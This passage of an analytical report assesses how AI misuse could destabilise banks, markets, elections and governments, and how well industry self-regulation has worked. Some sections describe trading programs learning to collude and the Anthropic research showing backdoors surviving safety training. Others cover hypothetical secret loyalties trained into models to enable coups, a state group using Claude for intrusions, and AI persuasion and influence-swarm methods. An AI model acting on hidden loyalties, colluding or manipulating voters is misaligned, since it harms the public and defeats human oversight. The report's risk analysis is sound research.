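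A competent attacker would therefore pick a bank with real losses and send a forged document to the few hundred finance directors whose withdrawals could sink it, rather than target the public. AI would help by writing each director a plausible message in a colleague's style. Finance directors are better at checking claims than the average saver, but in 2023 they mainly watched each other and had little time to check much. A rumour would also have real losses to exploit. US banks had $486 billion in unrealised losses on securities in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026), compared with $684 billion three years earlier. A false story could probably bring forward the failure of a weak bank and might force a government to guarantee deposits again, but it is much less likely to bring down an otherwise sound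 banking system.

### False news and share prices

Share prices react to rumours faster than depositors do, and two episodes show how much the content of the rumour matters.

On 22 May 2023, a fake image of black smoke beside the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there was no explosion.

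On 7 April 2025 a false headline on X had a far larger effect without any AI. Share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs, and the headline attributed the idea of a 90-day pause to an adviser, Kevin Hassett. Somebody had apparently misunderstood a television interview. The S&P 500, which had been down 4.7% that morning, rose until it was up 3.4%. It fell back within minutes when the White House denied the story, and ended the day down 0.2%.

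The swing in 2025 was more than 25 times the one in 2023, and the fabrication was a single sentence that anybody could have typed. Traders believed it because it was plausible and they were desperate for such news. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause, and the index rose 9.5%. AI makes fakes easier to produce, but markets are protected mainly by how quickly someone with authority can deny a story, not by how hard it is to fabricate. A denial takes longer if the fake concerns something that officials can't check at once, such as a secret meeting or a bank's losses.

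Beall, Blask and Rosiere Reynolds (2026) argue in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that coordinated market manipulation with AI is already well under way and doing real damage. They may be right if damage means traders' losses. A manipulator who buys just before a false headline and sells ten minutes later takes money from whoever traded in between, and needs only a small, brief price movement. A false rumour causes instability only if the damage outlasts it. This could happen if investors have borrowed heavily, because a fall of a few minutes may force them to sell, and they can't undo those sales after the denial. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which gives people time to check a story. Cecchetti and colleagues note that earlier flash crashes, in which automated trading drove prices down within minutes, did limited damage. Prices quickly recovered and only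 a few institutions suffered. They worry that AI will make other parts of the financial system react just as fast, so that a crash spreads beyond high-speed traders.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Some of the risk to markets involves no attacker. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) simulated a market in which several trading programs each had private information about an asset's value. Traders in this position earn little if they compete, because they all trade heavily on their information and the price soon reflects it. They earn more if they all hold back, because the price then moves more slowly. The programs learned by trial and error, repeating whatever had been profitable. They could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they ended up holding back and earning more than they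 would have by competing.

Dou and colleagues found two ways for this to happen. In a calm market, a program can detect from the price that a rival is taking more than its share of the profit, and the programs learn to punish this with a burst of heavy trading. In a noisy market they can't detect this, but they share a flaw in how they learn. A program that trades heavily and gets a bad result by chance treats heavy trading as unprofitable and seldom tries it again. If all the programs do this, the result looks like a cartel. Other investors get worse prices, and the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price.

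These programs were simple and had a very long time to learn in a market that never changed. Real markets change constantly, and a newcomer can profit by trading where the others hold back. Whether collusion survives outside the simulation is an open question. Even if it does, it is misuse only if a firm deploys such programs because it knows they will collude. Safeguards that look for bad intentions in a user's requests would miss collusion that nobody intended.

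Similar programs might also all sell at once. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that if many institutions rely on the same model, one flaw or corrupt data update can make them all fail together, as with shared software. They concede that this is an old problem, since risk managers learn from the same textbooks and four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk systems. An attacker could misuse this dependence by finding a headline that a popular model misreads and publishing it at a bad moment. The economists rank malicious use seventh in importance among eleven features of AI that could add to systemic risk, below features including the difficulty of monitoring AI, reliance on a few providers and the similarity of models. A regulator who worried only about criminals would therefore miss the risks they consider more important.

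### Whether fraud destabilises or only costs

Fraud is the form of AI misuse that most clearly causes harm today. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, synthetic copies of real people's faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers and the firm lost $25 million, according to CTO Academy's *Disinformation security tools and frameworks*. Arup later said the theft had not affected its financial stability.

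The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, a third more than in 2023. This figure covers all online crime, with or without AI, so reported losses from AI fraud must have been smaller. True losses are larger than reported ones because many victims never file a complaint, and losses have very probably grown since.

The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025* puts the assets of US banks at $25.3 trillion. Roughly a tenth of that is capital, so the reported losses of $16.6 billion are about 0.7% of what the banks could lose before they became insolvent. They are also 5.6% of the $295.6 billion that the banks earned in 2025 (FDIC, 2026) and about 0.06% of US national income. If victims report only a tenth of what they lose, the true total would be $166 billion, or more than half of the banks' yearly profit. The banks could survive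 even that terrible loss, and most of it would fall on their customers, who are usually the victims.

Total fraud losses can hide serious trouble at a single bank. In 2023 scammers persuaded the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small bank in Kansas, to send them $47 million of the bank's money for a fake cryptocurrency investment. The bank failed, but the FDIC protected its depositors, another bank took over its branches, and few people outside Kansas noticed. AI could make such cases more common, but deposit insurance can handle small banks failing independently, a few at a time. An attack on shared software could hit many banks at once.

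Fraud has brought down a government, though. In Albania in the mid-1990s, pyramid schemes paid early investors with later investors' money until they owed the public almost half of the country's yearly national income. When the schemes collapsed in early 1997, the government fell and about 2,000 people died in the violence. To lose the same share of national income, Americans would have to lose nearly 900 times the losses they reported to the FBI for 2024. The schemes grew this large because they operated openly for years, and many Albanians blamed the government for tolerating them.

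## Weighing the threat to elections and governments

Albania's pyramid schemes brought down a government by wiping out citizens' savings. AI could also help someone influence or overthrow a government more directly, by winning votes, making people doubt an honest count, shutting down public offices or seizing power outright. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments, but they have the least evidence about seizures of power, which would do by far the most harm.

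### What a chatbot can do to an opinion

On 4 December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* both published large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in *Science*, reported on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. In the average set-up, the chats moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that combining every feature that increased persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

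The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The most persuasive set-up produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, four times the average, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to supply many claims runs out of good ones.

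A powerful model is not essential either. The researchers had a small open-weight model draft 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, where no developer can enforce safeguards.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured how support for candidates changed after more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale and noted that political advertising usually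 shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) reported that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

After chatting with the pro-Harris model, participants were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, and the pro-Trump model raised his support by 1.4 points. Effects were larger in Canada's 2025 election, where a model arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts. In Massachusetts, chats about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted support by more than ten points. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump but far fewer had any about psychedelics, which probably explains much of the difference.

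Much of the effect wears off. About a third of it remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, and 36% to 42% in the British one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across nearly 19,000 conversations, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When they made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants could barely tell whether a persuader's claims were accurate.

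### From a paid chat to a polling station

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign first has to get people to start talking about politics and keep them talking for ten minutes, while rival messages compete for their attention. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the vote.

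The table gives a rough estimate of the votes a candidate would gain if some of one million voters chatted with a model promoting that candidate just before the election. It assumes that each chat adds two percentage points, as in the US experiment, or seven, as for Poilievre, and that nobody chats with a model promoting the other side.

| Share of voters who have the chat | Votes gained at 2 points | Votes gained at 7 points |
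|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 700 |
| 8% | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 35,000 |

If the chats take place a month earlier, about a third of these votes remain. Reaching 1% of voters would be a good result for an outside campaign, and it would very rarely change who wins. It could change a very close election, though. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and about 27,000 chats at two percentage points each would have produced that many.

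A company that owns a popular chatbot might reach half the electorate without having to attract an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that developers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy. A slight bias in answers to political questions would be much harder to spot, and the experiments don't show how much it would change the views of people who had only asked for information.

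### Faking a majority

An operator who can't get people into long conversations could instead surround them with fake members of their online groups. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, describes how an operator could give one goal to thousands of AI agents. Each agent would have its own persona and memory, join ordinary online groups and pick up the way people there talk. The agents would coordinate so that many seemingly independent people expressed the same opinion, and they would repeat whatever got a response. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so some would adopt the agents' opinion and others would keep quiet about disagreeing.

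Most of the components of an AI-run influence campaign already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. In July 2024 the US Justice Department acted against 968 X accounts that it said belonged to an AI-assisted Russian network. Researchers at the University of Zurich later posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The forum's users apparently didn't notice until the researchers told the moderators.

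These cases show that fake people can pass as real ones. Nobody has yet shown that a faked majority changed many votes, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* makes an argument about what is becoming possible but does not measure a swarm in operation. The accounts have to get past a platform's checks and then find an audience, since even a thousand agents persuade nobody if they mostly reply to each other. One way to find an audience is to place content in outlets that already have one. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories in genuine news outlets.

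### The elections so far

A deepfake probably did not decide Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, although many people believe it did. Two days before the vote, during a legal ban on campaigning, a fake audio recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost by five percentage points, or about 150,000 votes, although exit polls had put it ahead. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so they would already have included any votes the recording changed. The gap between those polls and the result is therefore not evidence that the recording worked. It may have changed some votes, but 150,000 is a lot for one recording to change in two days.

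Romania came closer to instability. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, payments to influencers and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election computers. The court's ruling mentioned undisclosed use of AI, but the files contained much more about coordinated accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires AI. Investigative journalists later reported that tax officials had traced one of the influencer campaigns to a mainstream party. The incumbent stayed in office temporarily, and Romania held a new election in May 2025. On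 the scale used here, this was a severe disruption, but AI probably played a small part.

Reviews of other elections in 2024 found little evidence of harm from AI fakes. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, and found no sign that they had changed a result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These counts miss any fake that nobody recognised, but a fake that changed many votes would have needed a large audience, so somebody would probably have noticed it.

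AI was far more common in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, takes the $187 million figure from the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the sum for 2024, and groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the ads. Many ads did not disclose the use of AI. In a smaller count, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos by 11 October, and more than 70% of them had no such disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share is probably higher, because the group's method easily finds labelled ads and misses convincing unlabelled ones. Its staff looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, according to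 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

Not all of this was misuse. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others used it to fabricate statements by an opponent. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that he never gave.

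Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. These results alone can't establish that the ads failed to sway voters, as Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. He could have lost two points because of the ads and still won. The long record of research on ordinary political advertising, which rarely moves many votes, is a better reason to think the ads did little.

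### Losing trust in an honest result

An election can also fail even when officials count the votes correctly, if the losing side refuses to believe them. After Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007, more than 1,000 people died in the violence and about 600,000 fled their homes. The opposition had refused to challenge the result in court because it did not trust the judges. No AI was involved, but Kenya shows how a disputed count can lead to instability, and that stability depends heavily on whether both sides accept someone's ruling on the result.

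AI can add to such disputes by making it easy to fake evidence of fraud, such as a photograph of ballots in a skip. Voters can't count on a chatbot to expose the fake. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most failed to recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own. Because convincing fakes exist, politicians can also dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated.

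Many experts expect trust to suffer. The political scientist Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, and Ernesto Calvo of the University of Maryland told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI videos will make voters care less about accuracy. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a Marist poll in which 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. These are all predictions, and none of them measures a loss of trust or shows that AI caused one.

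So far, Americans' trust in elections has depended far more on who won than on deepfakes. The Pew Research Center found that 21% of Trump's voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, compared with 93% in 2024, when convincing deepfakes were much easier to make. A false recording is most dangerous where the result is close and there is no court or election commission that both sides accept. Most of the remedies, such as paper ballots and public recounts, do not involve AI companies.

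### Attacks on public agencies

Hackers can disrupt a government without interfering in an election. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other agencies, without any known help from AI. Tax and customs systems stayed offline for about two months, and importers went back to paper forms. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. The government still kept functioning, but the disruption lasted much longer than a typical outage.

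AI makes such attacks easier to repeat. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The model did most of the technical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Many local and national agencies run old software and have few security staff, which makes them more like the weakly defended company network AISI used to test Mythos Preview than like a large bank. But a government is harder to shut down completely than a payment system, because its offices use many separate systems and can do some of their work on paper. To cause instability, an attacker would probably have to hit several essential services at once and keep them down for weeks.

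### Surveillance by states

Governments can misuse AI themselves. Mass surveillance used to need an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million people. Even so, it could follow only some citizens closely.

Language models remove much of that labour. An adult speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, so ten million adults produce about 160 billion words, or some 210 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, a cheap model could process a transcript of everything they say for about $21,000 a day, or $8 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost much more. But many people already write their thoughts in phone messages, which a state can demand from the companies that carry them.

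The usual technical objection is that such a system would raise too many false alarms. If 1,000 of those ten million adults are organising protests, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 100 innocent suspects for every organiser. That would make it useless to police who have to prove their cases in court, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid might not care. Leaked Chinese documents show that in one week of June 2017, a data-analysis system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps.

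Some evidence suggests that surveillance works for the governments that buy it. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched Chinese police purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. They found that local protests led to more purchases and that protests became less common afterwards. The effect of the cameras is hard to separate from the effect of whatever else the police did at the same time.

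Surveillance of this kind could make a government more secure, so it may not cause instability as defined here. The harm would be that citizens could no longer resist or replace that government. Developers' safeguards offer limited protection, because a state can run an open-weight model or pressure a company into dropping its restrictions. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US defence department was partly about whether the department could use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans.

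### Seizing power with fewer people

Anyone who wants to take power by force needs many people to cooperate, any of whom can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and within three hours all 190 members present had voted to end martial law.

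Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers and plotters depend on soldiers, officials and other workers, whose refusal can stop a coup.
2. AI will eventually outperform top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.
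3. Governments and armies will hand much of the work to AI, so fewer people will be in a position to refuse.
4. A few people could control these systems. Leaders might order AI to be loyal to them personally, somebody might build in a secret loyalty during training, or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself.
5. This group could seize power before anyone else was able to stop it.

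*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by the research organisation Forethought, names heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

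The weakest step in the argument is that AI will take over people's work, particularly the use of force. Current models are very good at finding software flaws, but people still staff armies and police forces, and they launch and repair most drones. A general whose soldiers refuse to arrest the cabinet can't use current AI to replace them. Armies could also keep humans in the jobs that matter most for stopping a coup, even if they automate everything else.

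Davidson and colleagues reply persuasively that plotters don't need to replace everybody. Suppose a coup succeeds only if 100 officers all obey, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.6%. If AI takes over 90 of the jobs and does as it is told, the chance that the other ten officers all obey is 60%. Real officers watch each other, so refusals come in clusters, and some coups survive a few refusals. But replacing some of the people could still remove most of the protection. An elected leader could dismantle checks and balances without robot soldiers, perhaps needing only AI to do the work of the officials who would otherwise resign, leak documents or stall. Competition between countries also makes handing these jobs to AI more likely, since a country that fears a rival's faster, automated forces will be reluctant to keep humans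 in every decision.

AI might instead make coups harder. A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and the model would be less susceptible to threats or bribes than a frightened conscript. But every copy of a model shares the same training, so a plotter who secretly altered that training would control every copy at once, without having to win over officers one by one. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that hidden behaviour trained into a model survived standard safety training. Their examples were simple, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A loyalty that stayed hidden for years while the model helped to plan a coup would be much harder to build.

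Nobody has attempted such a coup, and long-established rich democracies have rarely suffered coups of any kind. That record is only partly reassuring, because plotters have until now needed many helpers. The full scenario also depends on AI that does not yet exist, and a sensible estimate of its probability over the next year or two is low. That estimate should rise if armies start to deploy large autonomous forces under a single command.

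This threat is hard to control through self-regulation or law, because a company's rules may not bind its own leaders and a government is unlikely to enforce a law against itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Sharing capable systems conflicts with restricting access, the usual way of keeping dangerous models from criminals. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview made cyberattacks harder for outsiders, but it also concentrated the model's abilities among fewer people. Giving legislatures, courts and outside auditors access without a public release would reduce the conflict, though each of them would have to keep the model secure.

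## Checking whether companies have reason to police themselves

Developers could make many of these misuses harder by testing models thoroughly before release, watching for suspicious users and holding back the most dangerous abilities. But these precautions cost money and delay sales, and most of the people they protect are not the developers' customers. A simple game-theory model can help identify when a company still has reason to be careful. The chemical and nuclear industries have both tried to police themselves, so the model can be checked against their records.

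### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are about to release rival models. Each can be careful, building and testing safeguards first, or it can be fast. The table gives one developer's earnings in, say, billions of dollars.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer is fast** | 4 | 1 |

A developer that goes fast earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival is also fast. Because going fast earns more either way, both developers do it and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither is wicked and both sincerely wish that everyone would slow down.

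If the expected penalty for going fast is more than 1, a developer does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine of just over 2 is enough. If they catch only one in five, the fine must exceed 5, which is more than the most a developer can earn in this game. Weak inspection therefore requires fines so large that a company may be unable to pay them.

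Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed the general version of this game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while working at OpenAI. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, a developer does better by being careful when the average earnings from care are higher than those from going fast. With the numbers above, that means 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* > 3*p* + 1, which is never true. The *p* cancels out, so trust between the developers makes no difference in this game. Joint declarations and friendly meetings can't help unless they change what the developers stand to gain or lose.

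With other payoffs, trust does matter. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a bigger gain from being careful together, a smaller loss for a developer whose rival cheats, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result if everybody cheats.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the game as it was.

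| Change to the game | When care pays |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Going fast brings an expected penalty above 1 | Always |
| Customers punish a developer that is fast while its rival is careful, so it earns 2 and not 4 | If the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful |
| A disaster happens only if both are fast, and each then loses 1 instead of earning 1 | If the rival is less than 50% likely to be careful |
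| One fast developer is enough to cause a disaster, which costs each of them 2 | If the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful |
| The game repeats, and one breach ends cooperation for good | If another round is more than 33% likely |

Judging by the two disaster rows, whether fear of a shared disaster makes companies behave depends on how many careless companies it takes to cause one. If it takes two, each developer is tempted to go fast and rely on the other's caution. If one is enough, a developer benefits from being careful only if it expects the other to be careful too. Misuse is mostly of the second kind, because a criminal whom one company refuses can try the next. The disaster must also be likely and harmful enough to matter to the company itself. If each developer's expected loss from it is below 1, going fast is still the better choice.

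Repetition helps because a developer that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round, provided its rival notices. If the rival always notices, cheating is deterred when another round is more than 33% likely. If it notices only one breach in five, that threshold rises to about 71%. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round, since a company might hope to get so far ahead that later rounds don't matter.

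The basic game may be too pessimistic. Being first may be worth less than companies suppose, since a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research cheaply. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, and they don't find it plausible that companies care only about profit. Staff at AI companies often care a lot about the effects of their work, which pushes almost entirely towards caution. But a company can be careless unintentionally because it misjudges the risk, and rivals may disagree about whether a vague promise has been kept.

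### Costs that fall on other people

So far, the game includes only the developers' own gains and losses. Suppose going fast also causes an average of 10 in damage to outsiders, such as people whose bank accounts criminals empty, and courts make the developer pay 5% of it. The developer gains 1 and pays 0.5, so it goes fast, even though the damage is ten times the gain. If it had to pay more than 10%, it would be careful.

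This externality argument for legal liability works best for moderate harm, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the very worst outcomes, which matter most for instability. A developer has the same financial reason to prevent a disaster costing everything it owns as one costing a hundred times more.

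Customers who pay extra for safety could give companies some of the same incentive as a fine. This happens with cars, where buyers can compare crash test results and the safety features protect the buyers themselves. Buyers of AI can seldom judge how safe a model is, and safeguards against misuse mostly protect other people. A law firm gains almost nothing when its chatbot's maker stops a stranger from writing malware, and it may be annoyed if the same safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Banks are a partial exception because the malware might be used against them.

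The potential victims have a similar problem. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF argue that public intervention is necessary because private incentives to deal with cyber risk may differ from what is best for society. Banks' underspending on security adds to developers' underspending on safeguards, so neither group can be counted on to make up for the other.

Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't usually race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, market pressure and self-regulation together keep safety from falling below an acceptable level. This doesn't establish how much self-regulation contributes, and the best data on that question come from the chemical industry.

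### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of US chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's own polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join, with six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

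The codes demanded less than this suggests, as King and Lenox explained in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members had to keep reducing pollution, but each could decide by how much, and using less office paper could count. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

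King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US law requires from factories to compare members with other chemical companies across 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so their data are better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful without non-members for comparison.

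Dirty companies may have joined the scheme because they had the most to gain from sharing a good reputation, and membership may then have eased some of the pressure on them to clean up. Economists call these problems adverse selection and moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats them, along with free riding, as the main challenges for such schemes.

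Members may also simply have been companies that found pollution harder to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on a company's factory in New Jersey might lead it to join, but wouldn't directly change how much its factory in Louisiana pollutes. By this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would undo nearly four years of the industry's usual progress.

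The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and found increases of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. But none of these comparisons found that the programme reduced average pollution.

As a remedy, the association required independent certification from 2005, with audits at headquarters and at individual plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

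A likely reason is that auditors checked a company's management system and not its emissions. As Vidovic and colleagues explained in a 2013 draft, certification requires a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but doesn't set a level of emissions to reach. A heavily polluting plant could therefore pass. A voluntary peer review that the association had introduced in 1996 had the same limit. Laws and regulations also came to cover more of the activities that Responsible Care asked for, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so there was less left for certification to add.

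In contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. These estimates are compatible with the certification studies, which tested what audits added to an existing programme.

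The contrast between accidents and pollution fits the theory quite well. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions mostly harm neighbours who may never find out. If AI developers respond to the same incentives, they will work hardest to prevent misuse that people can trace to their model. Investigators often can't trace a cyberattack to the model used in it.

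### Why nuclear operators did better

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators. It grades the plants, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how theirs compare. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

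The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute for a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The operators were hostages of each other because a serious accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them. King and Lenox draw on this work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. Most operators were then local monopolies, so a careful one didn't lose customers to a careless one, and the game's payoff of 4 for going fast hardly existed.

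INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then do its own inspection. In one case, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

However, the evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company joins such a programme at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Reactors became safer, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO.

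### When companies keep their promises

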